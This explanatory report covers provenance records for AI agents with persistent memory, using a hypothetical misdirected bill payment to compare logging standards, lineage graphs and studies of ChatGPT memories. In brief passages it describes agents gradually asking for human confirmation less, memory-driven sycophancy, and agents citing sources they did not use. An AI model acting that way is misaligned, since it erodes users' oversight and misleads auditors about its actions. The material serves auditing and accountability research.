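# Provenance and accountability for AI agents with persistent memory and for multi-agent systems

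## Why agents that remember need a continuous record

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads its instructions, picks an action such as a web search or a payment, sees the result, and picks the next action. Many agents also keep notes from one conversation to the next. For these agents, provenance is a record of where each note came from, what later changed it and which actions used it. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. When an agent does damage because of something it read weeks earlier, whoever is accountable needs the provenance record to explain what happened.

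AI agents already do consequential tasks for people. *How are AI Agents used?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), analysed 177,436 agent tools dating from November 2024 to February 2026. It describes systems that can send email, use websites, run programs and move money, in many cases with very little human supervision. Much of this is now available to consumers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for August 2026, ChatGPT can complete tasks on some websites that require a login, may stay signed in for later tasks, and can start work when a new email arrives, pausing for the user's review at actions that need approval.

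A session is one continuous run or conversation. When it ends, the system clears the model's working context, which is the text the model is processing. Persistent memory is stored text or data that survives this clearing and goes back into the context later, and a memory item is one entry in it. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark concerned with when models should forget, describes one user's memory as a set of short statements, M = {m₁, …, mₙ}. ChatGPT may extract new items at every turn of a conversation, and Anthropic's assistant Claude may do so at the end of a session. When the user asks a question q in a new session, the assistant joins M to q to form a prompt p, and the model generates its answer from p. The simplest arrangement, which many deployed products use, includes all of M every time. The model then cannot distinguish a fact the user typed from a guess the assistant made or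 a claim from a web page unless the system has kept a label on each item.

Systems also rewrite stored memories by consolidating them, which means merging, summarising or rewording items into fewer or more general ones. Consolidation is a mass-market feature. In June, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that OpenAI was about to extend to free users a memory system called Dreaming, which synthesises memories and updates them over time.

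In a multi-agent workflow, several agents share a job and pass each other messages, or read and write a common store. At DBS Bank, for example, chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents help prepare credit memos, and people remain responsible for the final analysis (Lorica, 2026, *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*). *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents at Anthropic, one lead and 999 helpers, wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The first such proof, in September 2026, took dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days. The 1,000 agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a single database, so one agent's output became another's input with no person in between. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Li and Bye (2026) project that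 the computing hardware of the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, counting one continuously running session as one agent.

### A payment to the wrong account

Suppose a household uses an AI assistant to pay its bills. While looking up delivery times for the household's heating-oil supplier, the assistant reads a web page that gives new bank details for the firm. It stores a memory item with the supplier's name, the new account number, the page's address and the date. A few nights later, a consolidation step combines this item with a dozen others into a summary of the household's payment preferences. The summary keeps the account number but omits the page's address and the date.

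Three weeks later, an invoice arrives. A planning agent retrieves the summary and tells a payment agent to pay the supplier using the account number in the summary. The payment agent does so, and the money goes to an account unconnected to the supplier. Nobody yet knows whether the page was fraudulent, was a hacked copy of the real site, or contained a typing error.

The household will first want to know where the number came from, and then which step could have changed the outcome. The assistant could have declined to store bank details from a web page. The consolidation step could have kept the source. The planning agent could have compared the number with the one on the invoice, and the payment agent could have asked a human. Any answer will rest on records that a company with a stake in the dispute probably holds, so somebody has to ask whether those records can be trusted. The last question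 is who is responsible for the loss. It could be whoever published the page, the company that runs the assistant, the developer of the underlying model, the bank, or the household itself, which gave the assistant access to its money.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that carry lasting state, that consolidation can delete the precise identifier, date or handle that a later action needs, yet leave a summary that still does well on tests of recall. In the household's case, the memory kept the account number but lost its source. This was arguably worse, since a missing account number would have stopped the payment.

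### What the log of one session leaves out

Suppose the assistant's operator opens the log for the day of the payment. An invoice arrives, and the planning agent retrieves a summary of payment preferences. It sends an instruction to the payment agent, which calls the bank's tool, and the bank confirms. Each step is in order, no attacker's text appears in the session, and every agent stays within its permissions.

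For an agent that resets after each task, a log like that would be almost enough to judge its behaviour. According to Ding and colleagues, designers of such agents assume that an agent is behaving well if its current prompt is clean and its current tool calls are authorised. The assumption holds because nothing from an earlier task can reach the present one. With persistent memory, a fault can carry over. The cause of the payment lies in a session that ended weeks earlier, and the fault is already in the store, so filtering or inspecting today's prompt does nothing about it.

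Ding and colleagues call an agent "always-on" if it keeps an identity across restarts, holds durable state that it can change, and can use that state in later actions. They include an agent that wakes once a day if what it does then depends on state from earlier days, but exclude one that runs without pause and wipes its state between requests. If the state is consequential, they add an obligation called temporal accountability, under which the system should be able to record what information it had, when it had it and why it acted, and how to find and repair any state that later turns out to be contaminated.

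The Fermat experiment had the same boundary, but there it was harmless. Martin reports that Anthropic used an automatic filter to vet each command and file change before it took effect, and a second monitor to review all of the team's actions separately. But the agents started with 47 lemmas from the September project. Even a complete log of those 28.7 hours would not include the work that produced the lemmas, which is in some other log. This hardly matters for a mathematical proof, because a computer can recheck a lemma whatever its origin. But an account number has no proof to check, so whether to believe it depends largely on where it came from.

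So the record has to cover every write, update and reuse of an item, because omitting any one of these leaves a different gap. If the operator logs what the agents retrieve but not what they write, the household can trace the number to the summary but no further. If the operator logs the writes as well, the household can also find the original item and the web page. But without an entry for the consolidation step, nobody can show that the number in the summary came from that item and not from an old invoice. Without an entry for each later retrieval, the household can trace this payment backwards but could still miss two others that went to the same account.

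A record reconstructed afterwards is a poor substitute for a continuous one, because the web page may have changed by then and consolidation may have overwritten the memory item. A continuous record also lets someone intercept an action before the harm becomes irreversible, which is why the position paper *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires one. For example, a warning that an account number rests on a single unverified web page can prevent a bad transfer if it arrives in time, but a day later it is mainly useful in a legal dispute.

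Continuous recording creates a privacy problem, because a record that follows each item through its whole life holds much the same personal details as the memory does, perhaps for longer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, lists privacy-aware auditing among the problems still open. Recording can't be limited to the items that matter, because nobody can tell which those will be when the agent writes them. Ding and colleagues note that state which an agent writes and never reads is inert, but the supplier's new bank details also looked routine when the agent stored them.

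Researchers have so far put more work into how agents store and retrieve memories than into how to audit their use. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieving stored state, 200 with writing it, and 88 with auditing its use. They present these counts as estimates, not a census of the field. But they aimed most of their search rounds at governance work, so the imbalance in the wider literature may well be larger.

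### Log, provenance, influence and accountability

A system can have some of these four properties and lack others, as the household's payment shows, though people often use the four words as if having one meant having them all.

A log, or trace, lists prompts, tool calls, memory reads and writes, messages and outputs in time order. The assistant's log for the month would contain both the visit to the web page and the bank transfer, thousands of entries apart, but not the connection between them. Wang and colleagues distinguish traces, which make a run's artefacts available for inspection, from provenance, which models the typed relations among those artefacts, usually as a graph. Here, provenance would record that the item came from the page, that the summary came from that item and twelve others, and that the planning agent used the summary when it wrote its instruction.

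Even complete provenance doesn't show whether a memory item affected the outcome. Suppose the fraudster had also put the same wrong number on the invoice. The planning agent would still retrieve the summary, and the record would contain the same links, but the payment would be misdirected with or without the memory. An item's influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Hu and colleagues define the causal contribution of a party behind a system as the probability of the harm in the actual run, minus its probability in a run that removes or neutralises that party's decisions and holds other conditions fixed where that makes sense. The same subtraction works for a memory item. To use invented numbers, suppose the payment is misdirected in 97 of 100 replays with the summary and in 2 of 100 without the bad number. The item's influence is then 0.97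 − 0.02 = 0.95. With the doctored invoice, the second figure might be 96 in 100 and the influence 0.01. Hu and colleagues call their quantity a theoretical anchor and do not suppose that anyone observes it directly, because the run without the party never took place.

Tests of ordinary preferences also show a gap between having an item in memory and acting on it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gives an assistant the same preference at three levels of strength over several sessions, then independently tests whether the assistant knows the preference and whether it acts on it. An entry in the store, or even a correct answer about what the store contains, is therefore weak evidence that the entry shaped a given action.

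Influence is also different from justification. Wang and colleagues observe that "a false memory item can cause an action while supporting nothing". The supplier's new account number, for example, fully explains the payment but gives no good reason for it. An investigator who finds the item that caused an action still has to establish whether the agent had adequate grounds. An agent can also hold good evidence that played no part in what it did.

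Accountability is different because it attaches to people and organisations. A perfect record might show that the consolidation step dropped the source and that this omission was decisive, but the household would still bear the loss until a company accepted, or a court decided, that the step was the company's responsibility. Hu and colleagues describe how, without a record, each party blames another and responsibility is lost before anyone can assign it. They conclude that explicit provenance is necessary for responsible agentic AI. This seems too strong as a general claim, because a bank can refund a customer under its own rules without learning which agent went wrong, which is accountability with almost no provenance. Their argument fits the next stage much better, when the bank, the assistant's operator and the model's developer have to divide the loss and each benefits from a different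 account of what happened that month. For that stage, Hu and colleagues also ask what each party could reasonably have foreseen, which cannot be determined by measuring influence.

### When the memories are about the user

The wrong account number concerns the outside world and came from one page, and the supplier can say whether it is right. Much of what a personalised assistant stores is about its user, and the source of that information is harder to identify.

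Many such items are stored without the user asking the AI to remember anything. *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported in October on a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries, which found that the AI had initiated most of them and that they often included psychological or personal data. An entry the AI initiates can still repeat something the user plainly said, so the study doesn't directly count inferences, but people seldom dictate their psychological traits to an assistant. When an item is an inference, the user has no original sentence to point to and correct, and an accurate lineage record would list the conversations behind the inference and the model that made it.

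Suppose the household approves twenty small bills in a row without comment, and the assistant stores the item "prefers not to be asked about routine payments". This is a fair guess, but nobody said it, and it may later be why no agent stopped to ask about the heating-oil invoice. Ding and colleagues point to recent work on this pattern, in which routine interactions gradually make an agent less likely to ask for confirmation and lead it to do more unprompted, with no attacker involved.

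Stored items can also have effects well beyond the subject they came from. *PersistBench* tests for cross-domain leakage, where a memory from one part of a user's life intrudes on an answer about another, and memory-induced sycophancy, where stored facts about the user push the model towards telling them what they would like to hear. A single slanted answer is easy to miss and usually does little damage. But Hu and colleagues argue that agentic systems accumulate effects over weeks or months that no audit of single interactions detects. Their examples are a user whose effective choices narrow as they delegate more, and small discriminatory signals that compound across a population. They base this on earlier literature, not their own measurements, so the size of such effects in deployed assistants remains uncertain. Detecting them would require a record that links sessions. An auditor who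 opened any one of the household's twenty sessions would see only a person approving a bill. To see the change, the auditor would need links from all twenty sessions to the stored preference, and from the preference to the later payments.

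## What a provenance record contains

A record needs names for the things it connects and for the connections between them if it is to link twenty approved bills to a stored preference, and that preference to a later payment. A common starting point is *PROV-DM* (2013), a general standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) for describing where data and other objects come from.

PROV has three classes: entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or a car, and one entity can derive from another. An activity happens over a period of time, using entities and generating new ones. An agent is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, so the household, the company that runs the assistant and the assistant itself would all count. Because an entity has fixed aspects, a record can treat the same thing before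 and after a change as two entities, as in W3C's example of a car that someone drives from Boston to Cambridge. By the same reasoning, the versions of a memory item before and after an edit are two entities, and the record can keep both.

Derivation is harder to establish than use or generation. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The act of painting used that paint and generated the picture, but the picture doesn't derive from the paint. A chain of use and generation is therefore necessary for derivation but not sufficient, and W3C leaves open how to establish that a derivation occurred. Similarly, the household's consolidation step read thirteen memory items and wrote one summary, but those two facts alone don't show which item supplied the account number.

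Engineers who run large online services use a different kind of record, and OpenTelemetry is an open standard for it. The basic unit is the span, which represents one operation. A span has a name, start and end times, a status, descriptive attributes and the identifier of its parent span. A trace is a graph of spans with edges between parents and children. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds span types for creating an agent, invoking an agent or a workflow, and executing a tool. In April 2026 that document was still marked "Development".

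A parent–child edge shows which operation started which, but not what data passed between them. In the household's trace, the retrieval of the summary and the payment might both be children of the planning agent's span, with no edge linking the number in the summary to the number in the payment. The visit to the web page would be in a separate trace. Span links can join operations across traces, but the assistant's developers would have to create one whenever a memory item passed from one session to another.

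### Building the graph during a run, or afterwards

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover language-model agents. It makes an AI agent a subclass of PROV's agent and treats each tool execution and each model call as an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a particular model, with its provider and settings, and generates a response. Ordinary computing tasks go into the same graph. A developer adds one line of code to each tool and wraps the model calls, and the open-source program Flowcept then records inputs and outputs as the work proceeds.

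The test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model on a supercomputer predicts the effects of possible settings for the next one, and a scoring routine rates them. GPT-4o then picks a setting. Each decision feeds into the next, so one bad choice could affect later layers in a print of thousands. With the graph, a user can retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising decision at layer 2, or trace faulty data back to its source and forward to the layers it reached.

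This is an early demonstration. The live connection between sensors and simulation was still under development, so Souza and colleagues ran their five example queries on a workflow that imitates the real one. They don't report how much overhead recording adds. Their model also has no separate class for memory items, so the household's summary would have to be recorded as general-purpose data.

Flowcept needs access to the software while it runs, but an investigator who arrives later often has only a log. The order of calls in a log doesn't reliably show which calls depended on which, because neighbouring calls may be unrelated and a call may reuse a result from many steps earlier. Foster (2026) similarly argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that investigators have to reconstruct failures from partial orderings of events, not from a linear trace.

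*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that rebuilds the graph from the log alone. The program collects strings that identify each tool's output, such as filenames, web addresses and storage identifiers. It draws an edge from an output to a later call if the call's arguments contain at least one of that output's strings. Looser matches, such as shared values or search terms, become candidate edges. A language model then proposes corrections, and the program accepts only those that refer to existing nodes, respect the order of events and fit the graph's format. Exact, candidate and model-refined edges stay distinguishable, so a reader can keep only the exact ones. Wu and colleagues have annotated 10 traces by hand, with 234 dependency edges, and their full evaluation is still under way.

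An account number is a distinctive string, so this method would probably find a candidate edge from the household's summary to the payment. It would do worse with "prefers not to be asked about routine payments", which shares almost no text with the twenty approvals it is based on, so the language model would have to guess the connection.

### Nine relations

The same edge can therefore be recorded directly in one system and guessed in another. Wang and colleagues base their scheme on this difference.

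The graph has two kinds of node, evidence units and execution units. An evidence unit is an artefact whose content can be compared with other content, such as a web page, a memory item, a message or a claim. An execution unit is an occurrence with an actor and a time interval, such as a tool call, a memory write or a delegation. A typical log entry puts a call and its result on one line, so converting a log into a graph requires splitting such entries. The split is useful because an auditor can check whether a bank's confirmation of a payment is true, but for the payment call can check only whether, when and how it happened.

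Nine relations connect these units, in four families.

| Family | Relation | What it records | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Use | The software supplied an artefact to a step | Log |
| Procedural | Generate | A step produced an artefact | Log |
| Procedural | Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same location | Log if the store keeps versions, otherwise inference |
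| Causal | Trigger | A step happened because of this | Log if the software starts the step on an event, otherwise inference |
| Causal | Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without this | Inference only |
| Derivation | Derive | One artefact's content is a transformation of another's | Inference, or the agent's own declaration |
| Semantic | Support | The content, taken as given, warrants a claim or a step's precondition | Judgement, or the agent's own declaration |
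| Semantic | Contradict | Two contents cannot both hold | Judgement, or the agent's own declaration |
| Semantic | Invalidate | Later evidence of at least equal authority makes an item unusable as grounds | Judgement, or the agent's own declaration |

Use, Generate and Derive come unchanged from PROV. Support and Contradict have no counterpart there, because PROV describes how things came about but doesn't compare their contents. The other four relations are stricter versions of existing PROV ideas. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out a relation for "came after". Timestamps record the order of events instead, so nobody can mistake two neighbouring log entries for cause and effect.

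Here is the household's misdirected payment in this form, assuming the invoice showed the supplier's usual account number and the supplier later confirmed it.

| From | Relation | To | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page visit | generates | page text | Log |
| Memory write | uses | page text | Log |
| Memory write | generates | supplier item | Log |
| Supplier item | derives from | page text | Comparison of contents |
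| Consolidation step | uses | supplier item and twelve others | Log |
| Consolidation step | generates | summary | Log |
| Summary | derives from | supplier item | Comparison of contents |
| Invoice | triggers | planning step | Log, if the software starts planning when an invoice arrives |
| Planning step | uses | summary and invoice | Log |
| Planning step | generates | payment instruction | Log |
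| Payment instruction | derives from | summary | Comparison of contents |
| Payment call | uses | payment instruction | Log |
| Payment call | depends on | summary | Replay |
| Invoice | contradicts | summary | Judgement |
| Supplier's reply | invalidates | summary | Judgement |

The summary omits the page's address, but the graph still links the summary to the page if the operator recorded the consolidation step. Nine of the fifteen rows can come straight from a log. The other six contain most of what the household wants to know, including where the wrong number came from and whether it changed the payment.

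The table has no Support link from the summary to the payment, and it probably should have one. Whoever judges support takes the content as given, and a summary that states without qualification that a number is the supplier's warrants a payment to that number. The link would be correct even if the page was a fraud. A Support link therefore doesn't show that its source is true, and the system has to record how far it trusts that source in a separate label. The stored preference is a clearer case of influence without support. It may have led the payment agent not to ask, but a payment to a new account isn't routine, so the preference didn't justify paying without asking.

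An auditor who cares only about the grounds for claims can use a reduced version of the graph, which Wang and colleagues call evidence tracing. It keeps the semantic and derivation links, drops the procedural and causal ones, and adds "candidate" links where content could have flowed from an artefact to a claim but nobody has yet judged whether it supports the claim. In their worked example, the reduced graph keeps seven of the twenty links and adds four candidate links, one of which indicates that a discredited memory item may have reached the final answer. The reduced graph can't replace the full one, because two runs that took quite different steps can have the same reduced graph.

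### What more logging cannot supply

The most useful part of the scheme is its explanation of how each link can be known, because this limits what logging can achieve, however extensive it is.

A log can show that the planning step received the summary, but not that the summary affected the plan. To establish dependence, someone has to replay the step with the summary removed or changed, or track how information flowed through the run, and both methods have difficulties. Neither is needed when the software starts a step automatically in response to an event, because the cause is written into the program.

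Judging whether one piece of content supports another requires a reader to compare the two against a threshold fixed in advance. Without an agreed threshold, two careful readers can disagree about the same pair.

The weakest links are those the agent declares about itself, because it can cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory item it never mentions. Wang and colleagues likewise treat stated reasoning as text the model produced, not as an observation of how it reached its output. They store declared links separately from judged ones so that an auditor can count two kinds of mistake: citation errors, where the agent cited a source that doesn't support the claim, and attribution gaps, where a source supports the claim but the agent didn't cite it.

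Souza and colleagues answer the printer query about how a decision influenced later activities by following use and generation links to the last layer. This returns every later decision that the first one could have affected, which may be far more than it did affect. The query about the reasoning behind a decision returns the model's response, which is a declaration.

Wang and colleagues argue for logging an auditable agent's steps rather than every token, the fragments of text that a model processes. An ordinary log of steps already provides Use and Generate links, and a finer log adds neither dependence nor support. They would instead spend the money on the means to replay a run and on a protocol for human judgements.

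Replay has its own recording requirements. To rerun the consolidation, the operator needs the thirteen items as they were that night, the same version of the model and the same instructions. A token-by-token log of the payment session contains none of these. A snapshot of the memory store, which takes few resources to make, would supply the items. If the operator can't replay the run, they can still use the record to reconstruct events. The reconstruction can show that the planning agent received the summary, but not that the summary caused the loss.

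### Testing whether a record is right

Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests whether a system can recover a graph like the household's. They started from fifteen well-known works, followed citations in both directions and ended with 71 works, whose benchmarks fill 25 catalogue entries. No entry tests the complete chain from evidence and tool outputs, through memory updates and claims, to final answers, changes in the outside world and repairs.

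The gap is clearest for the provenance relations. Wang and colleagues sorted the benchmarks into six families and gave a family the top rating for these relations if any member had released correct labels for at least three of the nine, but no family qualified. Citation benchmarks label Support. Benchmarks that track untrusted data label its influence on an action, which is evidence for Depend-on, and debugging benchmarks label the step responsible for a failure, which is evidence for Trigger. Each of these kinds of benchmark has labels for only one relation. The catalogue has two memory benchmarks, and neither checks whether an item can be traced to its source. No benchmark scores whether a system repaired the damage.

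These findings describe only the catalogued works. The choice of starting works limited what the search could find, and the team coded the entries jointly, without an independent second coder. Wang and colleagues caution that work missing from their tables may still exist. But each family got the rating of its best member, so typical coverage is thinner than the ratings suggest. The team also doubts that more benchmarks of the current kind would help, because what's missing is labelled relations and runs that other researchers can replay.

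Labelling the relations is difficult because one run can have several defensible graphs. Annotators can disagree about how finely to divide the steps and whether a passage that was present but unnecessary counts as a dependency. If an agent planned for an event and then saw it happen, they can also disagree about which of the two triggered its next step. A benchmark that requires an exact match with one official graph therefore partly measures whether the system follows the annotators' conventions.

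Wang and colleagues describe three options without choosing between them. A benchmark could accept any graph that fits the trace under stated conventions. It could score individual links and give less weight to those on which annotators disagreed. Or it could use a minimal graph, in which every link is necessary to explain the output under replay. The minimal graph is the tidiest, but it would mishandle the variant of the household's case in which the fraudster also put the wrong number on the invoice. Either source would then have been enough to misdirect the payment, so neither is necessary, and the graph would not show that there were two. Weighted links look safer for investigations of harm, where investigators need to know about a second source of the same error. Whichever option it uses, the benchmark should report how far its annotators agreed, since no system can meaningfully score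 above that. It should also score logged links separately from inferred ones, because only the logged ones can be checked against the log.

Other measures avoid the problem of the official graph but have their own drawbacks. To test for missing entries, researchers need a reference system that records everything, because the log alone doesn't show what is missing. To test what share of the real dependencies a system recovered, they need at least one replay for each possible link. Testing internal consistency takes less work, because a program can search the graph for impossible sequences, such as a payment that used a memory item after something had invalidated it, without a known right answer to compare against.

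### How much detail to keep

Fine-grained records take up more storage, expose more private data, require more human labelling and make a system more complicated. Wang and colleagues list these drawbacks without measuring them. In the printer example, each layer adds at least eleven nodes to the graph, five for activities and six for data. A print of 2,000 layers would therefore add at least 22,000 nodes, not counting records of processor use or scheduling, which is still a small number for a database. Prompts and sensor readings probably take up more space, though PROV-AGENT can store pointers to large data files instead of the files themselves. A pointer is no longer reliable if its source changes or disappears, so a saved copy may be worth the space when the operator doesn't control the source, as with a web page.

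Complexity may be the harder problem. Developers have to instrument every tool, memory store and channel between agents, and overlooking one component, such as a separate program that consolidates memories overnight, can break the chain of provenance.

Wang and colleagues recommend matching the level of detail to the use. For low-risk question answering, links between claims and sources may be enough. An agent that uses tools needs a record of where each argument of a call came from, and a long-term personal assistant also needs the lineage of its memories and a way to invalidate and repair them. This is compatible with their advice to log only at the level of steps if the entries are complete, because a step's entry can hold the call's full arguments, and an investigator can later work out the origin of each one.

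Persistent memory makes the rule harder to apply because an item's use can change after it is recorded, as happened with the supplier's bank details. If any later task can read an item, its lineage has to be good enough for the riskiest of those tasks, or the operator has to stop the tasks that need better lineage from reading it.

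## How memory items keep or lose their sources

An item's lineage begins when the item is written to memory, and every later rewrite has to preserve it. The household's assistant recorded the lineage at the first write but lost it during consolidation.

### What triggers a write

The simplest trigger for saving a memory is a request from the user, such as "remember that I'm vegetarian". A model can also decide to save something during a conversation, as the household's assistant did with the account number. In other systems, a separate memory manager reads old conversations or logs and writes items with no user present. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in IBM's open-source library altk-evolve, where a language model reads the log of each finished task and extracts one to three short lessons for next time. Mem0, a commercial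 memory service, now also stores facts that the agent itself produced and treats them the same as facts from the user.

What triggered the saving of an item affects who can vouch for it. If the user asked the assistant to remember something, the user is the source, but if a model inferred it, nobody may ever have asserted it. altk-evolve addresses part of this problem by labelling each lesson as evidence from a success or a failure, based on an evaluator's verdict on the task and never on the model's own report.

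Wang and colleagues recommend recording seven pieces of metadata with every write. The metadata for two of the household's items might look like this.

| Metadata | Supplier's new account number | "Prefers not to be asked about routine payments" |
|---|---|---|
| Source type | Web page | User's behaviour |
| Time | When the assistant read the page | After the twentieth approval |
| Authoring agent | The assistant | The assistant |
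| Supporting evidence | Saved copy of the page | The twenty approvals |
| Transformation | Extraction | Inference |
| Confidence | Low, since nobody has checked the page | Moderate, since nobody said it |
| Update history | None yet | None yet |

The transformation entry lets a later reader distinguish what the agent observed from what it extracted, inferred or revised.

Ding and colleagues propose a longer record, s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩. Its fields are, in order, the content (v), the authority that lets the item influence actions (a), the users and tasks it applies to (c), whether it may change (m), its provenance chain (p), links to the decisions it influenced (r), its type (k, such as evidence, preference or policy) and the time (τ). A new record stays in quarantine until a validation step has checked its authority and provenance. They find that most memory systems explicitly represent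 only the content, and that 87 of the 435 works they cover touch on validation.

### Who writes ChatGPT's memories

The best evidence on what triggers writes in a real product comes from people who donated their ChatGPT histories to researchers. Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, recruited 80 regular users, nearly all in the United States or Europe, who had used their right under EU data protection law to obtain a copy of their data. Sixty-five of them had stored memories, 2,050 in all, from 1,058 conversations. (This is the study behind the October press report on ChatGPT's psychological profiles.)

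ChatGPT's exported data marks each memory write as a call to an internal tool named "bio", so the team could trace each entry back to the user message just before it. They searched those messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed such a request, and ChatGPT initiated the other 96%.

Zaman and Hoque (2026) found almost the same split in a larger study of other countries, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, which examined 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for trigger phrases in several languages, allowed for misspellings, and found a request before 4.64% of entries. Both teams looked only for set phrases in a single message, so they would have missed requests like "from now on, assume I'm vegetarian". But even if they missed four requests for every one they found, ChatGPT would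 still have saved more than three-quarters of the entries without a request.

A memory item can be accurate even if nobody asked for it. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well each memory followed from the user's history, and it rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings were for memories based on uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't access. Their headline figure, that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote, is harder to interpret because it comes from the average share of a memory's words that appear anywhere in the user's history. It falls to 47% when memories are compared only with the message that triggered the write. The history also includes earlier memories, so an item that repeats a guess from one of them can look well grounded.

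A source label would help most for the 23% of memories that needed at least some inference. One participant wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." The guess is reasonable, but the stored memory looks exactly like something the user said. Zaman and Hoque describe a more sensitive case, in which a question about current symptoms is stored as a lasting trait, such as "User experiences a persistent dry cough". They give examples but don't report how often this happens.

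Both studies cover memories that ChatGPT saved one at a time during a conversation. The newer system, which OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced in June 2026, draws on many conversations at once. A memory may not have a single message preceding it, so researchers can't simply repeat the analysis.

ChatGPT users now get more information about sources than they once did. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* said that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". Now a list may appear under an answer showing sources that contributed to it, such as a past chat, a file or an email. But OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns that the list may not show every factor, and that the summary of what ChatGPT remembers may omit details. The list also doesn't trace each sentence in memory to its source. One user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Memory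 Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, that it had become harder to tell what the model knows from what it is inferring. Where the option is available, users can switch back to the older list of separate items.

### How consolidation separates a fact from its source

Suppose the household's summary contains this sentence: "Pays the heating-oil supplier by bank transfer, to the account ending 4471, within a week of the invoice." The payment method comes from a chat with the user, the account number from the web page, and the timing from a pattern in past payments. No source contains the whole sentence, so a text search for it would find nothing. A search for the account number would find the page if the operator had kept a copy, but it wouldn't show where the payment method and timing came from.

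To produce the sentence, the consolidation step also has to determine whether two names refer to the same firm, because the web page might use a trading name and the invoice a registered company name. If it wrongly merges two firms, it attaches one firm's account number to the other. This could also explain the misdirected payment, but nobody could confirm it without a record of the merge.

The third problem is the timing, "within a week", which began as the assistant's guess about a habit but is worded in the summary as confidently as the rest. The next consolidation will take the sentence as input and may build on it. Ding and colleagues discuss a related failure, provenance-role collapse, in which memory kept as plain text loses its attributions and the agent assigns facts to the wrong source.

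Repeated consolidation can also damage the content. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) used several benchmarks to test agents that kept condensing their experience into text. Their performance could improve or level off at first and then decline, in some cases to below that of the same agents without memory. One cause was that agents grouped unrelated episodes before generalising from them. The same experiences also produced different memories depending on the order and grouping of the updates. To explain an item, the record should therefore list its sources and show how the consolidation step grouped and ordered them.

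Ordinary software bugs can have the same effect. When Jayaram and colleagues turned their research system into a product, they found that an earlier version of the consolidation step rebuilt each merged item's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the number of lessons merged into the item and a label that another team relied on. A separate bug counted a lesson twice if the model repeated its number within a merge. Neither bug would have made the text of a memory look wrong.

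The fix was a conservation rule, under which each merged item carries a count of the lessons behind it and the counts must add up to the number of original lessons. In one run, 290 lessons became 191 items. Of these, 144 came from one lesson each, so the other 47 had to account for the remaining 146. If the model leaves a lesson out of its merges, the software carries that lesson through unchanged. The test takes little compute and can run after every consolidation, but it checks only the number of lessons behind each item, not which lessons they are.

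### Why one source field is not enough

Zep (2026), a company that sells memory systems for agents, explains in a blog post why a fact in agent memory needs more than a single field for its source's identifier. A conventional data pipeline copies or converts one value at a time, so each output has one input and one identifier is enough. A language model may draw on any subset of the sources in its prompt, so each fact f needs a set of parents, P(f) = {e₁, e₂, …}. When the system decides that two entries are the same, the merged entry needs the parents of both, P(f₁) ∪ P(f₂). A single field loses all but one of these parents, and it can't record which later source made a fact invalid.

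The links between facts and their sources form a graph, because one source can support many facts and one fact can have many sources. Zep keeps each raw source, called an episode, exactly as it arrived. An episode might be a chat message, part of a document or a database record. A language model extracts people, firms and other entities from the episodes, along with facts that connect them. Zep links each entity and fact to its episodes as it builds the graph, so nobody has to reconstruct the links from logs. If a later episode repeats or contradicts a fact, Zep adds that episode to the fact's links.

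In Zep's example, a system derives the fact "Patient has a penicillin allergy" from a hospital record, a lab report and a chat message from the patient. A clinician who sees only that sentence can't tell whether a doctor or the patient reported the allergy. If the fact links to its sources, the clinician can open all three. The software can also filter facts by source, because a label on a source, such as "verified", can be read from every fact derived from it.

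The filter needs a rule for facts that have both verified and unverified parents. Zep lets the developer require either that at least one parent be verified or that all of them be, and recommends choosing based on which mistake would be worse. Missing an allergy is dangerous, so one verified parent, or even none, should be enough to raise a warning. A false record that a patient consented to a procedure is worse than a missing one, so every parent of that record should be verified.

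The right rule also depends on how the parents combine, which a plain set doesn't record. If three sources each report the allergy in full, one verified source is enough. But the household's sentence takes the payment method from a chat and the account number from a web page. If only the chat is verified, an "any parent" rule would pass the whole sentence, including the unverified number. Storing the method and the number as separate facts, each with its own parents, would avoid this.

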